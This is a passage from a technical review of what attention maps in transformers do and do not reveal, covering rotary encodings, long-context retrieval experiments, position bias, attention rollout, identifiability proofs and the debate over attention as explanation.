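| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 1.00 |
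| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 1,001 | −0.39 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.81 | −0.42 |

The fast pair distinguishes neighbours because its contribution changes sign between one step and two, but that contribution is nearly the same at 1 step and at 1,000. The slow pair's contribution barely changes between neighbours, though it does differ between a region 1,000 tokens back and one 20,000 back. The slow pair also barely weakens a content match over the first thousand tokens, which makes it more useful for finding distant material. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) points out that even the slowest pairs eventually rotate out of alignment.

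Two experiments support this division of labour. In Mistral-7B, Oskin kept only the 15 slowest pairs of each key more than 1,024 tokens old. On documents of 8,000 tokens, the loss rose by 0.032 nats, and the model still found all 38 planted facts. With only the 15 fastest pairs, the loss rose by 6.85 nats and the model found none of 30. The second result is hard to interpret because the change also cut the attention sink's share of the attention weight from 46% to 0.05%.

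Bayram's version is more selective, targeting the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2. Zeroing the 32 slowest-turning of the 128 numbers in these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random ones left it at 98%. A milder change to 16 numbers lowered accuracy to 88.5% in retrieval heads but had no effect in other heads from the same layers, and it barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text. Qwen2.5 also depended on the slow-turning numbers, but the same change raised its perplexity on ordinary text by 10%, so it must have used them for more than retrieval.

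### Finding a passage by word or by description

If slow pairs do most of the matching, the exact position of a distant token should hardly matter. Oskin tested this by editing the positions of the stored keys in Mistral-7B in 25 ways, one of which gave every distant token the same position. The model recovered a planted seven-digit code in all 7,500 trials, with the digits in the right order even when they all had the same position. Oskin's explanation is that heads in the early layers had written the order into the digits' keys and values when the model first read them. Positions far outside the range used in training caused failures. When Oskin moved the code to 100,000 tokens back, about three times that range, the model recovered it 21% of the time.

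The wording of the question mattered much more. Oskin attached a name to each code and asked for the code either by that name or by a description that shared no content word with the passage. For example, a model asked about "the pet" would have to find a passage about "the cat". Each document contained three decoys in the same format, and the models could attend to the whole text. Most figures in the table are based on 81 or 82 questions, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B with the exact word is based on only 16. Unless marked otherwise, the description questions came with a worked example near the end of the document.

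| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens back | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens back | – | 17% | 75% |
| Description, longest distance | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| The same without a worked example | 11% | 16% | – |
| Exact word, longest distance | 89% | 94% | 94% |

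The longest distance was 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the Llama models. The larger Llama model could use descriptions much further back than the smaller one, but both failed completely at 128,000 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the near and far tests used different background texts, which may explain part of its drop in performance. The tests for each of the other two models used the same kind of text at every distance.

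Rotary distance doesn't seem to be the cause. Oskin moved the right passage to just beyond the most recent 8,000 tokens and left only three competing passages in the distant part of the context. Mistral-7B then found the code by name in 24 of 25 cases and by description in one.

Asking the models to name the described thing before giving the code raised correct answers from 9 to 56 out of 81 for Mistral-7B and from 13 to 61 for Llama-3.1-8B. Once the model had written the name, it could search for that word. This fits the head census, in which the distant-reading heads also relied on earlier occurrences of the current word.

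These results cover one artificial kind of fact and three models with the same basic design, all released in 2024 or earlier. Oskin notes that a similar collapse occurs on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the planted fact share no words. Neither result shows that today's strongest models have the same weakness.

### Position bias

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The models did best when that document came first or last, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Moving it to the middle could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), in which Li, Li and colleagues repeated the test on newer models.

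With 20 documents in English, the gap between the best and worst positions for the relevant document was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still had a U-shaped curve, and some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Letting the DeepSeek models reason before answering flattened their curves. The smallest gaps may be partly noise, since there were only 500 questions per position. The test was fairly easy, because the other 19 documents were random and irrelevant.

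One common explanation is attention itself. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes earlier work in which tokens at both ends of the input receive large weights regardless of content, and proposals to correct this by rescaling the weights. But part of the weight at the beginning goes to attention sinks, so large weights in the first column of an attention map are a poor explanation of why a model uses the first document well.

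The bias could also exist without appearing in any single map. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a U-shape for untrained models from the causal mask and the residual stream alone. A hypothetical two-layer model reading three tokens shows how this can happen. Every head attends evenly to all the positions it can see, so every map is flat, and each layer's output is half the old stream and half the attention average. The last position then gets shares of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 from the first, second and third tokens, so the middle token has the least influence.

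Chowdhury leaves open the possibility that training can overcome this starting point, and the small gaps in large models suggest that it largely can. Training may also create its own bias. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work that traces the U-shape to the kinds of retrieval that training requires, and notes that some models favour the beginning and others the end.

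Average attention by distance doesn't reliably predict retrieval. Dangal and Shakya (2026) found in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that the average weight on a token 80 steps back was 92% lower than on one 5 steps back in GPT-2, and 82% lower in OPT-1.3B. But across the small models they tested, the speed of this decline didn't predict how well a model picked the right name from four planted facts. To show that attention causes the bias against documents in the middle of long inputs, researchers would have to change the weights on those documents and see whether the gap in accuracy closes.

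### Attention in reasoning traces

A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before it answers, and it has to read back over them. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 of these reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's weights over pairs of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences. These sentences tended to state a plan, express doubt ("Wait…") or check earlier work, while routine calculations received little attention from these heads. Heads that were selective on one half of the problems were usually selective on the other half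 too (a correlation of 0.67).

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether later sentences depended on an earlier one by blocking all attention to it, in every head and layer, and measuring how much the model's predictions for later tokens changed. In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first suggested 20, proposed a check in sentence 12, and then calculated 19. Blocking sentence 12 strongly affected sentence 43, where the model identified the discrepancy, and sentence 66, where it explained the mistake.

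Blocking attention creates conditions that were absent from the model's training, so the researchers compared the results with those of a less disruptive method. They had the model write the rest of the trace 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, then compared which later sentences appeared. The two measures had a modest average correlation of 0.20, which rose to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads had a similar correlation, 0.22, with its effect on later sentences.

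Removing receiver heads gave equally modest support. The intact model solved 64.1% of a set of problems. With 256 of its 1,920 heads removed, it solved 48.8% if they were receiver heads and 52.7% if they were other heads from the same layers. The difference was significant only with 512 heads removed, when the model solved 27.7% and 37.3% respectively. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it receives. Receiver heads are therefore a reasonable way to find sentences worth testing, but a sentence they attend to heavily may have little effect on the answer.

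Counting is a simpler task that shows more clearly how reasoning changes attention. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 short records through a long text and asked models to count them. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answered immediately, their main retrieval heads spread attention over most of the records. When the models reasoned first, they listed the records, and certain heads attended to each record just before the model wrote it.

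Models counted poorly when they attended to all the records at once. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of 12 models without reasoning fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for 20. Reasoning raised each model's accuracy, averaged over all counts and text lengths up to 20,000 tokens, by 28 to 63 percentage points. The heads that attended broadly still affected the answer. Removing 32 of them from Qwen3-8B changed its count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for removing random heads from the same layers.

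Reasoning can also fail, because the model has to find every record in turn. If it has a 2% chance of missing each one, it will find all 20 only about 67% of the time.

### Long reach without long-range use

In the counting task, the model attended to most of the records but still gave the wrong count. Oskin produced a starker failure by replacing the stored values of a distant passage with artificial ones and leaving its keys unchanged. Between 70 and 99% of the attention to distant text still went to the right passage, as an attention map would have shown, but the model recovered the code in none of 16 trials.

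Ordinary text also produces long-range attention with little apparent use. In Oskin's census, distant function words and punctuation received a sizeable share of the non-sink weight, but a copying rule based on the heads that attend most to these tokens improved the prediction of Mistral-7B's output by at most 0.14 percentage points. Conversely, a model may read distant text successfully with little attention on it. When a model found a code 128,000 tokens back, distant tokens received only 6.7% of the weight on average, with a peak of 23.5% in one layer.

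### Long distances in short steps

Information can also travel a long way through several short attention steps. If a head in the first layer moves it from position 1 to position 5, a head in the second layer moves it to position 9, and a head in the third moves it to position 13, the information has travelled 12 positions, but no map shows an attention distance of more than 4. By the same arithmetic, a model with 32 layers that can each attend 4,095 tokens back could pass information across about 131,000 tokens.

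Even reading a planted fact directly can take two steps. Oskin hid the passage with the code from Mistral-7B until a chosen point in the question, again with three decoys in the document. If the passage became visible just before the name in the question, the model gave the right code in 75 of 81 cases. If it became visible just after the name, the model never gave the right code, although it could attend to the passage throughout its answer. In related tests, the model also failed if the passage was hidden again before it wrote the digits. The model apparently had to identify the passage when it read the name and then return to it to copy the code, so a map of the attention from the answer alone would not show the first step.

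Dangal and Shakya suggest that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks act as relays that carry context forward over short distances. Inserting commas at clause boundaries helped the models they tested keep predicting well over 40 to 80 tokens, and helped more than inserting random words at random places. They then added a constant to the attention scores of all the proposed relay tokens, which raised the weight on them by 16 to 24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B, and may have harmed a larger Llama model.

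Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of how much attention they receive. The evidence is limited, since they confirmed the increase in weight only at a distance of five tokens and ran each Llama model with just two random seeds. But it fits a relay, in which information has to reach the intermediate token before attention to that token can be useful.

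Short steps of attention do not always combine to carry information over a long distance. Oskin also planted pairs of passages in which the first referred to the second and only the second contained the answer. The question shared a rare word with the first passage but none with the second. At long range the model never found the answer, even when it had read the document with full attention. The stored keys and values of the first passage contained nothing usable from the second, so the model would have had to connect the two passages while writing its answer.

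## What the mathematics says a weight leaves out

When Oskin replaced the values of a distant passage and kept its keys unchanged, Mistral-7B still attended to the passage but couldn't recover the code in it. That was one experiment on one model, but some of what an attention map omits follows from the attention formula itself, and examples with two or three tokens can show it.

### How long the value vectors are

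A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, but the attention map records only the weight. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3. After multiplication by the head's output matrix, the first token's value vector has a length of 0.1 and the second's has a length of 2. The first token then adds a vector of length 0.07 to the result, while the second, despite its smaller weight, adds one of length 0.6, which is more than eight times as long.

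Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed plotting these products instead of the weights. They write a head's output at position i as

$$y_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

where x is the vector at a position, W_V and b_V produce its value, and W_O is the head's output matrix. Their norm-based analysis replaces each weight A_ij with the length, or norm, of the vector A_ij f(x_j). The result is still a table with one cell per pair of tokens, so the usual displays work, although the rows no longer sum to 1.

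For BERT reading passages from Wikipedia, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) was on average 22% of its mean. The weight is therefore a fair guide for many tokens, but the exceptions are systematic. BERT's separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph in these passages, receives very large weights. The larger the weight on it, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little, as an attention sink does. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with weight (0.06), so a map overstates how much common words like "the" contribute.

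Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted word alignments from a transformer that translated German into English. In the best layer, using norms instead of weights lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%, compared with 28.4% for the statistical program fast-align. These error rates were calculated by matching each German word with the English word the model had just read. When the model had written "a" and was about to write "student", heads in the early layers attended to "ein" and those in later layers to "Schüler". Anyone who assumes that a row always concerns the next word will therefore misread the early layers by one position. Koehn and Knowles also found an offset of one position in their German maps, but their network was recurrent, so the cause may have been different.

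### Which way the value vectors point

A vector's length leaves out its direction. If one token adds (0.6, 0) and another adds (−0.6, 0), norm-based analysis shows two large contributions, but their sum is zero. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on the rest of the model.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a model simple enough to calculate the effect of direction. It classifies texts as positive or negative with one attention layer and one linear layer. With a single head, its score is

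$$f=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(w\cdot v_t)$$

where α_t is the attention weight on word t, v_t is the word's value vector and w holds the weights of the linear layer. A text with a score above zero counts as positive. An attention-based explanation ranks the words by α_t alone.

LIME, a perturbation-based method, ignores the inside of the model. It replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, records the scores, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per word. Lopardo and colleagues proved that for long texts without repeated words, the coefficient is approximately

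$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t\,(w\cdot v_t)-\alpha_t^{\circ}\,(w\cdot v_t^{\circ})\right)$$

The circles mark the weight and value that the placeholder would have at that position in a text made only of placeholders.

Suppose "popular" has a weight of 0.5 and w·v = 0, while "questionable" has a weight of 0.2 and w·v = −3. If w·v is also 0 for the placeholder, LIME's coefficients are 0 for "popular" and 1.5 × 0.2 × (−3) = −0.9 for "questionable". The attention weights rank "popular" first, although it has no effect on the score, and they can't show that "questionable" lowers the score because a weight is never negative. In a similar real example from Lopardo and colleagues, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a text, but none of the other methods did.

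Gradient-based explanations measure how the score responds to a small change in a word's input vector. For one head, the gradient is

$$\nabla_t f=\alpha_t\left[W_V^{\top}w+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(w\cdot v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s\,(w\cdot v_s)\Big)W_K^{\top}q\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the word's value. The second is the effect of changing its key, which alters the attention weights. Because α_t multiplies both terms, gradients and attention weights tend to agree in this model, but Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models.

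LIME can also miss a large contribution, because it gives a word a coefficient of zero if the word contributes exactly as much as the placeholder would. The derivation covers only one layer, with no feed-forward network or residual stream. Real transformers do much more with a head's output before making a prediction, so their attention weights are unlikely to be a better guide than they are in this simpler model.

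### Positions that already contain other positions

The labels on an attention map are tokens, but after the first layer a head reads vectors that already mix several tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT came from the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions. Even so, a trained linear map could recover the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors.

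Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. The first, attention rollout, averages the heads' maps in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix I, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged.

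Take three tokens and two layers. In layer 1, the second token attends only to the first. In layer 2, the third token attends only to the second. Everywhere else, tokens attend to themselves. Neither map links the third token to the first, but rollout does:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.25&0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

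The 0.25 in the bottom left corner comes from the route from the third token through the second to the first, with a factor of 0.5 for each step.

Attention flow, the second method, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest amount that could flow between two points. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow from the third token to the first is 0.5. The flows to the second token and to the third token's own input are also 0.5. The three flows add up to 1.5 because the method calculates each one as if the others didn't exist. Flow is therefore better at picking out a group of relevant tokens than at ranking them. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the sequence length, and *AtMan* (2023) describes it as impractical for large language models.

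Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. The table gives the rank correlation between these effects and each kind of attention score.

| Scores | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.69 | 0.29 |
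| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow are much better than the last layer's raw weights, but the first layer's raw weights do almost as well. The advantage was also small in a version of BERT that classified film reviews, where the last layer's correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Both methods use only the attention weights, so they ignore the value vectors. If the second token's value in layer 2 were zero, nothing would reach the third token, but rollout would still give 0.25. Both methods also ignore the feed-forward networks. The equal split between attention and the residual stream is another assumption. If attention adds a vector only a tenth as long as the one already in the stream, a fairer share for attention would be about 0.09, and the 0.25 would fall to less than 0.01. *Interior interpretability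 with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words like "influence" only for the rollout calculation, not for what happens to the model's vectors.

Averaging the heads counts a head that contributes little as much as one that contributes a lot. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, point out that rollout also leaves out the final classifier. An image model's rollout is therefore the same whichever class is being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes. Several newer methods take the classifier into account by multiplying each weight by its gradient before combining the layers.

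Causal masks add a further problem, because every position can attend to the first token and that token's share builds up across layers. Chowdhury's three-token example, in which every head spreads its weight evenly over the visible tokens, is in effect a two-layer rollout. With 12 layers and the same even weights, the last token draws shares of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 from the first, second and third tokens. Abnar and Zuidema developed their methods for models without a mask, and they recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

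### Different weights with the same output

Suppose the values of three tokens are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an output of 20. So do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The middle token has most of the weight in the second case and almost none in the third, but the rest of the model receives the same number each time.

Brunner and colleagues proved that long inputs always allow such alternatives. Let δ be a change to one row of weights. The output and the row's sum stay the same if

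$$\sum_j\delta_j v_j=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j\delta_j=0$$

The first condition gives one equation for each entry of the value vectors, and the second adds one more. With n positions and value vectors of length d_v, at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions of change satisfy all these equations. For 2,048 positions and value vectors of length 128, that is 1,919 directions. In a causal model, this figure applies only to the last row, because earlier rows have fewer positions to attend to. Row 500 has at least 371 such directions, and the first 129 rows may have none.

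The new weights must also stay non-negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is possible, but a weight close to zero can't be reduced much. If the first token in the example had nearly all the weight, the output would be close to 10, and only rows that weight the first token heavily could produce that output. Sharply concentrated rows can therefore be much more constrained than one would expect from the count.

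A more serious objection is that a head can't produce every row of weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the weights have to come from queries and keys with a limited number of entries. Suppose the keys in the example are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Any query then gives scores that rise or fall in equal steps, and the only row the head can produce with an output of 20 gives each token a weight of one third.

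For larger inputs, the rank of the score table before the softmax can be no higher than the length of the keys. (The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others.) Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small classifier with keys of length 64 and constructed 1,000 alternative maps for each of a sample of film reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. All the alternatives met Brunner's conditions, but each needed a score table of rank higher than 64, so the head could not have produced them. These alternatives were random, though, and the head may be able to produce others. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner's proof suggests, but still not guaranteed to be unique.

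The proof also covers only one input at a time. If the middle value in the example rises from 20 to 40, the two rows no longer give the same output: 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 gives 28, while 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 gives 20.4. A weight therefore still shows how the output would change with a different value at that position, even if the weight can't be recovered from the output alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models still work with other weights.

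Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of each row that has no effect on the output, and they call what remains effective attention. In the example, all three rows reduce to the same effective weights of about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These give an output of 20, but they don't sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative. The third token now has the largest weight only because its value is the largest number. Effective attention therefore summarizes what reached the output but doesn't recover where the head attended.

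Effective attention identifies some weight that had no effect. In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, raw and effective attention were the same for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and differed more as inputs got longer. The large weights on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi's norm-based analysis. Norm-based analysis works at any input length and measures the size of each contribution, whereas effective attention only removes weight that cancels out.

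### Nested brackets and flat maps

Even with all of this corrected, a map may not reveal how a model solves a task. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies the task of predicting the next symbol in a string of correctly nested brackets, where "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. The textbook solution uses a stack. The program adds each opening bracket to the top and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the bracket on top determines which closing bracket may come next. One would expect a transformer's map to show each position attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that did this.

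Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. They proved that such a model can predict perfectly at every length only if each matched pair cancels out in the second layer, so that inserting "()" anywhere changes at most the scale of the result. A string may contain any number of matched pairs, so if each left even a small remainder, enough of them would outweigh the one bracket that matters. Given suitable first-layer vectors and a large enough feed-forward network, this balance condition is also sufficient.

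A completely flat map can meet this condition. Consider the string "[()" after a start token whose value is zero. Let "[" at depth 1 have the value u, and let "(" and ")" have the values p and −p. With a weight of 0.25 on each of the four tokens, the head's output is

$$0.25\,(0+u+p-p)=0.25\,u$$

The feed-forward network uses the direction of u to determine that "]" is the only closing bracket allowed. After another "()", the output is u/6, which has the same direction, and the model rescales it to a standard length before using it. Every row of the model's attention map is uniform, yet the model solves the task exactly through its values and feed-forward network.

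Training doesn't reliably lead to the stack pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but most of their attention maps didn't look like a stack. When models differed only in their random starting point, their maps of the same string had an average squared difference of 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random maps. This difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to one simple design, so the variety depends a lot on the architecture.

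These trained models are weaker evidence than the proof. They did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't learned a fully general method. A model that had learned one might have a more orderly attention map. Adding a training penalty that encouraged matched pairs to cancel, but didn't require a stack pattern, improved accuracy on long strings.

Orderly maps can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 96% accuracy. In one layer, the tokens attended to closing brackets, which looks meaningful but doesn't help with copying. The residual stream already carries each token to the output, so the model didn't need attention.

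### From single maps to single components

The results on flat maps, values and alternative weights all concern attention maps. Plotting norms or including the final layer, for example, can address part of the problem by adding missing information. Another theorem by Wen and colleagues applies more widely. They proved that setting some weights to zero in a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can almost certainly produce a good approximation of any given smaller transformer. Two models can therefore share a weight matrix and compute entirely different functions. Someone studying only that matrix can't distinguish the models, whether it belongs to the QK circuit, the OV circuit or a feed-forward network.

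This theorem proves only that such pairs of models exist. Nobody trains a model by deleting weights from a random network four times as deep, and the theorem doesn't show how often ordinary training produces components that are misleading when examined on their own. It also doesn't rule out methods that follow several components together. Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict research on circuits, such as the two-head account of induction by Elhage and colleagues.

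## Testing whether the weights explain the prediction

By 2019, many researchers were presenting attention weights as the reason a model had classified a text as it did. Several groups tested this by changing the attention weights of trained models, or by training models differently, and checking the predictions. Most of these models were recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers, which limits what the results show about attention heads in transformers.

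### Shuffled and substituted weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models in which an LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital records and answering questions about news articles. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

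They compared the weights with two such measures. One is the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, is how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. For tasks with two classes, the figures are for one class.

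| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, words kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the last column, a simpler network replaces the LSTM, and each word's vector depends only on that word. The figures there are higher partly by construction, because the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, as in Lopardo's one-layer model. Still, the LSTM results are low compared with the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. Noise among unimportant words should have lowered that agreement too.

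Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of the trained models and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, much of the weight was on the word "waste", but shuffling the weights among the words changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 when the two sets put weight on entirely different words. The divergence often came close to 0.69. For the film review, the search found weights concentrated on "was" instead of "waste" that gave the same prediction.

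The LSTM is probably why changing the weights usually had little effect on the prediction. If it has passed the evidence from "waste" to every other word's vector, and each vector alone would give a probability of 0.01, then any weights that sum to 1 also give 0.01. The prediction still depends on the word in that case, whatever weight its position gets. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words there are strong evidence, and moving weight away from them did change the prediction.

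### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words contributed to those vectors. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed.

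Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for between 84 and 90% of documents. This is partly because the text is redundant. For example, several sentences of a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

Researchers tested the whole ranking by removing weights from the top down until the predicted class changed, and compared this order with others. Suppose three vectors have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and contribute 0.2, 1 and −1 to the score per unit of weight. The score is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2, and a positive score means a positive review. Removing the vector with the largest weight leaves rescaled weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a score of 0.2, so the class doesn't change until the middle vector is removed too. Removing only the middle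 vector gives a score of about −0.14, which changes the class to negative. A ranking by gradient, meaning how fast the score rises with each weight, would have removed the middle vector first.

Gradients had the same advantage in the trained models. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. The attention order still usually did better than a random order.

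When a recurrent model attended to hundreds of words, removing them in either order often took out a large share of the text before the decision flipped. Decisions flipped much sooner when a convolution had mixed each word only with its near neighbours, and sooner still when the words weren't mixed at all. In models with unmixed words, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. The encoder is therefore a large part of the problem in both these results and Jain and Wallace's. Serrano and Smith note that they didn't test models with several heads or with self-attention.

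### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from substitute weights. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights, and the other layers were trained with it. Jain and Wallace replaced that layer's weights with new ones chosen separately for each text. For a 179-word review, they could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output number, so it isn't surprising that they found alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that keep more of the model intact and ran them on the two-class tasks.

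Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. When they trained models with uniform weights, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews. On two news tasks it fell by less than 0.01. Testing substitute weights reveals little about attention on a task that the model does equally well without it, so they dropped the news tasks.

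Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to see how much attention weights vary from that alone. The weights were similar from run to run on short film-review sentences but differed widely on the records of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less impressive.

The next experiment used fixed attention weights in a small network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

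| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from their fourth test. Instead of altering weights text by text, they trained a complete new model a to imitate the predictions of the original model b while attending elsewhere:

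$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, KL measures how much their attention weights α differ, and λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. On film reviews, one such model had attention weights that diverged from the original weights by 0.405 on average, while its predictions differed by 0.014 on average and its F1 score was 0.906. But for the same change in prediction, the weights could not be changed nearly as much as in Jain and Wallace's search.

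For the comparison in the table, Wiegreffe and Pinter used models whose attention weights were pushed further from the original's. The one for film reviews still had an F1 score of 0.905, yet the small network performed poorly when given its weights. So the original weights carry information about the words that an arbitrary substitute lacks, but this doesn't show that the original model relied on them. The LSTM computes its weights after processing the whole text, so they could also convey its prediction if it puts weight on positive words after classifying a review as positive.

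### Unique, faithful or plausible

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. If a prediction can have only one correct explanation, a second set of weights that produces the same output refutes the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject that requirement because attention may provide one explanation among several. If an explanation only has to be plausible, substitute weights are irrelevant, and the test is whether people find the attention map convincing.

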